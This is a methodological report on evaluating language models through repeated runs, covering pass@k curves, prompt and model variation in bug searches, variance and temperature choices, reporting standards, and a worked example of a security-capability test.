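Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that crossing pass@k curves are easy to misread because the estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers. Yang's test requires strong evidence both that the trained model leads at some small k and that it trails at a larger one. Of nine published models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence, only one passed, narrowly, and none passed after a correction for the number of tests.

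The limit on answer length can also hide or create a crossover. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31 percent of its answers, compared with 12 percent for a trained version, DeepScaleR-1.5B, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. There was no crossover at this limit, but a clear one at 32,000 tokens. Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two with 7 billion showed no clear loss.

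A small number of problems caused the losses. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. Many of the hardest problems became several times easier, but on 2 to 3 percent of the problems that the base model could solve, training led the model to settle on one wrong answer, so more runs would mostly repeat the same mistake. The trained model still failed on most of these problems when it was given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

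Whether training narrows the range seems to depend on how long it lasts and which problems it includes. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a set of mathematics problems for 20 rounds. Between rounds 5 and 20, pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Those attempts contained no right answers to reinforce, so this method, unlike GRPO, must have worked by making wrong answers less likely.

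Cai and colleagues instead gave models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models' score, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions came from a teacher model, so this result doesn't show that a model can widen its range without outside help.

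In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that training on hard problems does the most to extend what a model can solve, but that long training on them can make the model forget how to solve easier ones. They suggest that the gains are visible on unfamiliar tasks, but that forgetting can hide them on familiar ones such as mathematics. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) shows that the curves must cross if, roughly, training makes the model worse at enough of the very hard problems that the base model occasionally solves. The paper uses this condition to reconcile Yue and colleagues' results with those of ProRL, a longer training run whose developers reported that the trained model stayed ahead. But the ProRL model was one of the two small models that fell behind in Yang's test, so even this counterexample depends on the problems and the token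 limit.

These experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the effect on frontier models could be larger or smaller. Still, an evaluator shouldn't take a higher pass@1 as proof that a new version of a model can do everything the old one could.

### Varying the prompt

Users can't retrain a closed model, but they can change its instructions. Suppose half of the reasonable prompts for a search give the model a 20 percent chance of finding a bug on each run, and the other half give it none. Someone who picks one prompt at random and uses it ten times finds the bug 45 percent of the time. Someone who picks a new prompt at random for each of ten runs finds it 65 percent of the time. The average chance per run is 10 percent in both cases, but the first person risks using a useless prompt for all ten runs.

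Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, prove a more general version of this result. Varied prompts raise the chance of at least one success if they change the odds of success and none of them is much worse than the original. To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 100 solutions to each of a set of short Python exercises.

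| What changed between attempts | Exercises solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.1% |
| The role given to the model, such as mentor or innovator | 82.6% |
| The problem-solving instructions | 89.9% |
| An irrelevant passage of text | 81.6% |

In another test, adding ideas about how to solve the problem helped most. Unrelated ideas, such as flavours for baking recipes, didn't help, and neither did repeating the question word for word.

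On HumanEval, higher temperatures generally raised coverage when the prompt stayed the same, and varying the prompt raised it further at each temperature. The benefit of varying prompts can disappear if the final answer is chosen by majority vote, which discards rare answers. Some of the improvement in the table could come from better instructions rather than more varied ones. A comparison with 100 attempts that all use the best single instruction would separate the two effects.

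Rewording a prompt doesn't necessarily produce new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five ways of asking for a more original metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest versions, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 percent. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, and that increase could have been due to chance. So for a bug search, it seems better to give each run a different kind of flaw to look for than to reword a general request.

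### Reasoning in other languages

Changing the language a model reasons in can also vary its answers. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) inserted a short phrase in one of 15 languages at the start of a model's reasoning, then made it give its final answer in English. They asked four models 100 open-ended questions, 15 times each, and counted how many answers differed in substance.

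Qwen3-8B gave an average of 4.3 distinct answers out of 15 when it reasoned in English and 5.4 when it reasoned in other languages. Hebrew produced the most, with 6.2. Across the four models, reasoning in a language other than English raised the share of distinct answers by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points on average, and mixing languages raised it further. Answers tended to vary more in languages whose internal representations in the model were less similar to those of English.

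Another model rated the answers as slightly worse on average. The largest drop was for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoning in Hebrew, from 96 to 89 out of 100. Since the questions had no right answers, we don't know whether the extra variety would help a model solve more problems. Using a different language might help if it leads to a different approach, but a model that reasons less accurately in that language could also fail problems it would otherwise solve. This would be straightforward to test on proofs or programming problems, because a computer could check the answers.

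### Using several models

Changing the model is the most direct way to avoid a blind spot that comes from training. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a comparison by the security company Echo, which had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three open-source projects with the same harness and validation process. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

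Unreliable runs of a single model could produce this pattern too, so it doesn't by itself show that the models notice different things. If a program contained 297 issues and one model had a 16 percent chance of finding each of them in any run, three runs would give nearly the same counts as Echo's three models.

| | Found once | Found twice | Found three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo's three models | 100 | 20 | 1 |
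| Three runs of one imaginary model | 101 | 19 | 1 |

Mitchell's article reports no repeated runs of a single model, so Echo's counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Other studies suggest that real models repeat themselves more than the imaginary one, because some issues are much easier to find than others. On average, two of Echo's models shared only about 9 percent of the issues that either found. When Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each of their models twice, the two runs shared between 35 and 83 percent. The comparison isn't direct, because they searched a different program and checked findings differently, but it suggests that differences between the models account for a good part of Echo's low overlap. Running each of Echo's models three times on the same projects would show how much.

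The models disagreed partly about what counts as a flaw. In one case, GLM-5.3 gave an issue the top rating of critical and Mythos put it one step lower, at high, while GPT-5.6 Sol didn't count it as a flaw because the documentation described the behaviour. Testing reduced the rating to low. A model that appears to have missed an issue may therefore have noticed and dismissed it.

The searches cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, so a team already paying for Mythos could add the other two for about a sixth more. The same $303 would pay for about 13 searches with GLM-5.3. As with the repeated small-model scans of Pillow, that might be better value, but Echo's results don't show how many new issues those searches would find. Using one harness for all three models made the comparison fairer, but any blind spot in how the harness divided the work could affect all three.

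### Using a different method

A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. It avoids a model's blind spots because it doesn't have to recognise a flaw by reading the code. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's security research team Project Zero, compares a fuzzer called Fuzzilli with BigSleep, which uses a language model to review new code and write tests that trigger any bugs it finds. Google runs both on V8, the part of its Chrome browser that executes JavaScript.

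From April to September 2026, BigSleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli filed 316. Fuzzilli had more reports labelled as vulnerabilities, with 178 to BigSleep's 95. After Groß excluded duplicates and reports that led to no fix, BigSleep had 45 and Fuzzilli had 37.

The overlap between the specific bugs they reported was 25 percent, but Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate it. Timing is a likely reason, since Fuzzilli usually tests new code within a few hours and BigSleep runs once a day. If developers quickly fix a bug that one tool reports, the other tool can't report it, even if it would have found it. Duplicates can also be hard to match. In May, one of Fuzzilli's test cases stopped working on the day the reporting system filed it, most likely because developers had fixed the same bug under another report.

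Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that the overlap in what the two tools could find in principle was roughly 60 percent. The lower figure covers only what both tools reported in everyday use. Even with a 60 percent overlap, there were many vulnerabilities that only one of the tools could find, and Groß recommends using both.

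## How should runs and temperature be chosen and reported?

An evaluator needs to know what a result is for before deciding how many times to run a model. An agent that succeeds at a task in 30 percent of its runs has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (pass@5) and a 0.2 percent chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). A report should therefore state which measure it gives. Pass@1 is appropriate for an ordinary user, pass@k for an attacker, and pass^k for a system that has to work every time.

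An attacker may be able to afford a large k. AISI estimates that each attempt at its simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so $10,000 would pay for more than 100 attempts.

Showing that an attacker will probably fail takes many more runs than the attacker would make. Suppose an evaluator wants to show, at 95 percent confidence, that k attempts at a task have at most a 10 percent chance of success. The highest acceptable p satisfies (1 − p)^k = 0.9, and n failures in a row rule out anything higher when (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing gives

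n / k = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28

The evaluator therefore needs 285 failures and no successes to make this claim about an attacker with ten attempts, and over 2,800 for an attacker with 100.

Tests should use the same temperature as the system people will use. For most leading commercial models, that is the developer's default, and the report should say so. For an open-weight model, the test should also include a temperature suited to the number of attempts users could make.

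### More tasks or more runs?

An average score is uncertain for two reasons. The tasks in the test might be easier or harder than other tasks of the same kind, and the model might have been lucky or unlucky on the day. With N tasks and k runs of each, the variance of the average score is

Var = (B + W/k) / N

B, the between-task variance, measures how much p differs from task to task. W, the within-task variance, is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. The square root of Var is the standard error, and the true average usually lies within about two standard errors of the score. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) proves a version of this formula for tests that mark each answer right or wrong, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same split for scores in general. Extra tasks reduce both parts of the variance, while extra runs reduce only W/k.

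Extra runs reduce the standard error only if a model's results on the same task vary between runs, as the two imaginary models that both average 50 percent illustrate. Model A solves every task half the time, so B is 0 and W is 0.25. On 100 tasks, its standard error is 5 percentage points with one run per task and 1.6 with ten. Model B always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, so B is 0.25 and W is 0. Its standard error stays at 5 points with any number of runs because every repeat gives the same result as the first.

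Real models fall between these extremes. Miller works through a case where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes B 1/12 and W 1/6. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

If adding a new task takes no more resources than running an old one again, new tasks are at least as good for estimating the average. The next table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for different ways of dividing 400 queries between tasks and repeated runs.

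| How the 400 queries are divided | Model A | Model B | Success probabilities spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 tasks, 4 runs each | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 tasks, 20 runs each | 2.5 | 11.2 | 6.8 |

Good tasks are often expensive to build, though, and an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do on a particular task has to repeat that task. Running each task once also can't show which kind of model is being tested, since the first row is the same for all of them. A second run would show this, because Model A's two results would differ on about half the tasks, while Model B's would match on every task.

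Tasks from a single benchmark can differ in this way too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, compares a set of questions about simple tables of data with a set that asks whether an argument is logically valid. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on both sets. The models were more consistent on each table question, but the table questions differed more from one another. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic set, and extra questions would help more with the table set.

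NIST also distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, meaning performance on the wider set of similar questions. The formula above is for generalized accuracy; for benchmark accuracy, B drops out, and enough runs can reduce the uncertainty almost to zero. With 100 tasks, four runs each and evenly spread success probabilities, the standard error is 2.0 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.5 for generalized accuracy. A model can therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark while it remains unclear whether it is better at that kind of task.

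The formula can also help evaluators notice faults. Zhang and colleagues ran four open models 50 times on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,187 exam questions. The best and worst runs of Qwen2.5 7B were 1.3 percentage points apart, close to the 1.2 the formula predicts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 10.0 points, although the formula predicts about 1. Chance variation largely averages out over 12,187 questions, so something else probably went wrong in at least one Llama run, such as a limit that cut answers short. Zhang and colleagues instead treat gaps like this as evidence that a single random answer per question is unreliable. An evaluator who had only a faulty run would have no reason to doubt it.

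### Why repeated runs don't count as extra tasks

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 tasks 50 times each and treats the results as 1,000 independent observations. If the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The correct figure is 6.6, because repeated runs of one task give no information about the others. Averaging the runs of each task first, then calculating the standard error from the 20 averages, corrects the mistake.

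Tasks that resemble each other cause the same problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 points to 1.34 when he stopped treating the questions as independent and used clustered standard errors, which allow for questions that share a passage. A bug search needs the same adjustment if several of its test flaws come from one program.

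*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, handles both kinds of repetition. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It uses about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks, and typically runs each task eight times. To estimate the uncertainty, METR redraws the families at random, with replacement, then the tasks within them, then the attempts at each task, and recalculates the time horizon for each redrawn set. It gives less weight to tasks from large families, so a task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task on its own.

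The confidence intervals are wide, often running from half the estimate to double it, and METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on the full set of tasks but just over 7 hours when the public tasks, about 15 percent of the set, were excluded, mainly because it did very well on a few long public ones. More attempts at each task would have done little to show which figure was more accurate.

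*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) separates the effects of tasks, benchmarks and harnesses on an agent leaderboard. Adding tasks averages out the differences between them, but evaluators need to test with several harnesses to average out the variation that harnesses cause. An evaluator who used one harness should therefore make claims only about the model's performance with that harness.

### Does a lower temperature save runs?

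Blackwell and colleagues think it is sensible to set the temperature to zero and fix the seed, unless the evaluator wants creative answers or needs to test the default settings. Fixing both makes scores vary less, so a stable result takes fewer repeats. Miller instead advises against changing the temperature, unless the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature.

His argument follows from the variance formula. Suppose the success probabilities on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at T = 1, so that W is 1/6 and B is 1/12. At T = 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so probabilities above 0.5 become 1 and those below 0.5 become 0. W falls to 0, but B rises to 1/4. With one run per question, the total is 1/4 at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature doesn't reduce it. With six runs per question, the total falls to 1/9 at T = 1 but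 stays at 1/4 at T = 0.

A lower temperature can also change the average. If the success probabilities are spread evenly from one-third to 1, the average is 67 percent at T = 1 and 75 percent at T = 0. In practice, the average can rise or fall. Zhang and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.4 points higher on a test of following instructions and 4.2 points lower on a test of reasoning about stories than it did on average across 50 answers sampled at T = 0.7.

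Blackwell and colleagues' results show a similar shift. With the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on their larger set of direction questions rose from 55 to 59 percent. The low temperature made the measurement more precise but also changed the quantity being measured. They suggest repeating a test until the uncertainty interval is less than one point wide, and this shift is four points.

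The two recommendations serve partly different purposes. Blackwell and colleagues want another laboratory to get the same score when it repeats the test, while Miller wants to know how well the model would do on similar questions at its usual settings. Miller's advice is better for an evaluator who needs to know what a model can do, especially since a temperature of zero can hide successes that the model reaches only occasionally.

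### When to stop

Blackwell and colleagues measure uncertainty with a prediction interval, which is meant to contain the average score of a future test:

x̄ ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′)

Here x̄ is the average score over n repeats of the whole benchmark, s is the standard deviation of those scores, n′ is the number of repeats in the future test, and t comes from a standard statistical table. They suggest adding repeats until the interval is narrow enough. They rarely needed more than three repeats with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed.

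This rule can stop too early by chance. If the first two repeats get the same score, s is zero and the interval has no width. On a test of 100 questions where scores typically vary by 2 points from run to run, two repeats tie about one time in seven. A minimum of ten repeats would largely prevent this. The interval also applies only to the same questions, so it can't show how the model would do on new ones.

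An evaluator who only wants to show that a model can do a task may stop at the first confirmed success, but one who wants to estimate a success rate has to fix the number of runs in advance and finish them all.

### Reporting a list of findings

Pass@k scores a run that finds one flaw the same as a run that finds six. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) propose counting the distinct valid results a model produces in k attempts. Each task needs rules for which results are valid and when two count as the same.

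They estimate this number by applying the pass@k formula to each result separately and adding up the answers. Suppose ten runs produce four confirmed flaws, one in all ten runs, one in five, and two in a single run each. Three of those runs picked at random are certain to include the first flaw, and they have a 92 percent chance of including the second and a 30 percent chance of including each of the others. Three runs would therefore find 2.5 distinct flaws on average.

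Le Bronnec and Yokota tested four open-weight models at three temperatures, with reasoning on and off, for 24 combinations in all. Two of their five tasks concern software. In one, the model repairs a known vulnerability, and two working repairs count as the same if they change the same set of functions. In the other, the model writes test inputs to expose mistakes in faulty programs, and the score is the share of 6,422 groups of faulty behaviour they reveal.

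The average quality of a single attempt was a poor predictor of the results of several attempts. On the repair task, none of the five combinations with the best single attempts was among the five that produced the most distinct working repairs in ten attempts. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased the number of distinct useful results in 38 of 40 comparisons across the five tasks, even though the average single attempt got worse in 25 of those 38.

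Le Bronnec and Yokota also tried showing the model its earlier outputs and asking for something different. This reduced the number of distinct repairs by 12 percent on average and made almost no difference to the test inputs. It did help when models searched for evidence to answer a question. Independent runs are therefore a reasonable default for work on software, and they let the evaluator use the formulas for independent queries.

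Wrong results don't affect the measure, so a model could do well while producing many false alarms. A report on a bug search should therefore also give the number of claimed flaws that someone had to check and reject. It should state the rule for merging duplicates and the number of runs that found each confirmed flaw. Readers can use those counts to work out what fewer runs would have found and to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered.

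### What evaluators do now

Evaluators commonly run each task five to ten times. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 averages most coding scores over five trials at default sampling settings. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 models in which the researchers also ran each task five times. AISI ran its simulated network attack ten times per model.

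These numbers are usually enough for an average over many tasks, but they say little about a task that the model never solves.

| Test | Runs per task | Highest success probability compatible with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's coding tests for Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 45% |
| Princeton University's tests of agents | 5 | 45% |
| METR's time-horizon tasks | typically 8 | 31% |
| AISI's simulated network attack | 10 | 26% |

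Tests of dangerous abilities sometimes use pass@k instead of an average. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares leading developers' tests, mentions pass@5 results in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Five attempts may be far fewer than a determined person would make. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, pass@5 is 10 percent and pass@100 is 87 percent.

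Safeguards can also affect what a test measures. Digital Applied reports that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, switched to an older model partway through because of a safety refusal. The resulting scores reflect what users of the public product would get, but they can understate what the underlying model can do.

For some of the most serious risks, the number of runs matters less than it used to. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later Anthropic system card, calls the evaluations for the company's upper thresholds on chemical and biological weapons and on autonomy "largely vibe checks", because models keep getting top scores on the formal tests. Repeating a test that a model nearly always passes can't show how much more the model can do.

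### What official guidance asks for

The most specific official advice on repeated runs is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to "run multiple trials per item" and to balance the number against their budget. It also tells them to "document and justify" the temperature, top-p and top-k, and to state whether they combined the trials by averaging, majority vote or pass@k. The guidance gives no minimum number of trials and recommends no temperature. It mainly covers tests in which a model's answers to questions are graded. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but it refers readers elsewhere for the details.

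One of its recommendations is especially useful for choosing a temperature. Evaluators should adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results from another. Otherwise they may choose a setting that only happened to do well on the tasks they tried, and the reported score will be too high.

In January 2026, the US agency NIST released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), which it describes as preliminary best practices for voluntary use, and invited comments until 31 March. In their comment, the Princeton researchers quote the draft's acknowledgement that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", which supports reporting more than an average. But they object that the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic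 requirement, because a single run can't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails unpredictably. An agent that always fails the same tasks can be fixed or kept away from them, which isn't possible when its failures are unpredictable.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to developers that have signed up to it and whose models pose systemic risks. Under its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), they should in many cases adopt "at least the state of the art". According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers must use methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model and match the capabilities of people who might misuse it. The listed measures include more computing power per task, better tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The International Network notes that an appendix also requires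 evaluations to be valid and reproducible. If likely attackers could make 100 attempts, a test that matched their capabilities would have to estimate the result of 100 attempts, even if the evaluator made fewer.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has to say whether a model can find missing permission checks in web applications, for example a page that lets any user read another user's messages. The people most likely to misuse the model could afford about ten runs per application. The evaluator therefore wants to know how often ten runs would find such a flaw.

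The evaluator collects 36 unrelated applications, each with one known flaw of this kind that became public after the model's training cutoff. Six are for a pilot and 30 are for the test.

In each run, the model must submit a script that carries out the forbidden action on a running copy of the application. The run succeeds if the script works on the flawed version and fails on the repaired one. Before testing the model, the evaluator confirms that a known attack on each application passes this check, because a broken check would make the model look incapable.

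The pilot consists of five runs on each of the six applications, at the temperature the model will run at when in use. Someone reads the failed runs to see whether the model refused, ran out of tokens or misunderstood the instructions, and fixes what can be fixed. If the model finds a flaw during the pilot, it can find that kind of flaw at least sometimes, and the main test will measure how often.

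If the weights are open, the evaluator also pilots a higher temperature. Thirty runs at each setting can detect only a large difference, since three successes at one setting and six at the other could easily be luck. Unless one setting is clearly worse, the evaluator should use both in the main test, with a full set of runs at each, and report the results separately.

The main test is ten runs on each of the 30 applications, or 300 runs per temperature. Using 30 runs on each of ten applications would use the same number of queries but support a much weaker claim, because it would test only ten independent applications. If the model found nothing in those ten, ten runs might still succeed on up to 26 percent of similar applications. With 30 applications, the limit is 9.5 percent. If the model finds the flaw in 4 of the 30, the evaluator should report a rate of 13 percent, with a 95 percent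 confidence interval of about 4 to 31 percent.

If the model finds nothing, then before publishing, the evaluator should run it a few more times on only the code that contains each flaw, as in Heelan's shorter test. The evaluator should also examine any application on which the model kept submitting the same rejected attack, in case the rejection was a mistake. Zhang and colleagues examined 18 mathematics problems on which a model gave consistent answers that were nearly always marked wrong, and found that 8 were mislabelled or ambiguous.

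The evaluator could then publish a statement like this, with the model's version, the date, the harness and the token limit filled in:

"At the developer's default temperature, the model produced no working attack in ten runs on each of 30 web applications with a known missing permission check. At 95 percent confidence, ten such runs would produce a working attack on fewer than 10 percent of similar applications. This result does not cover other harnesses, other temperatures or more than ten runs per application."
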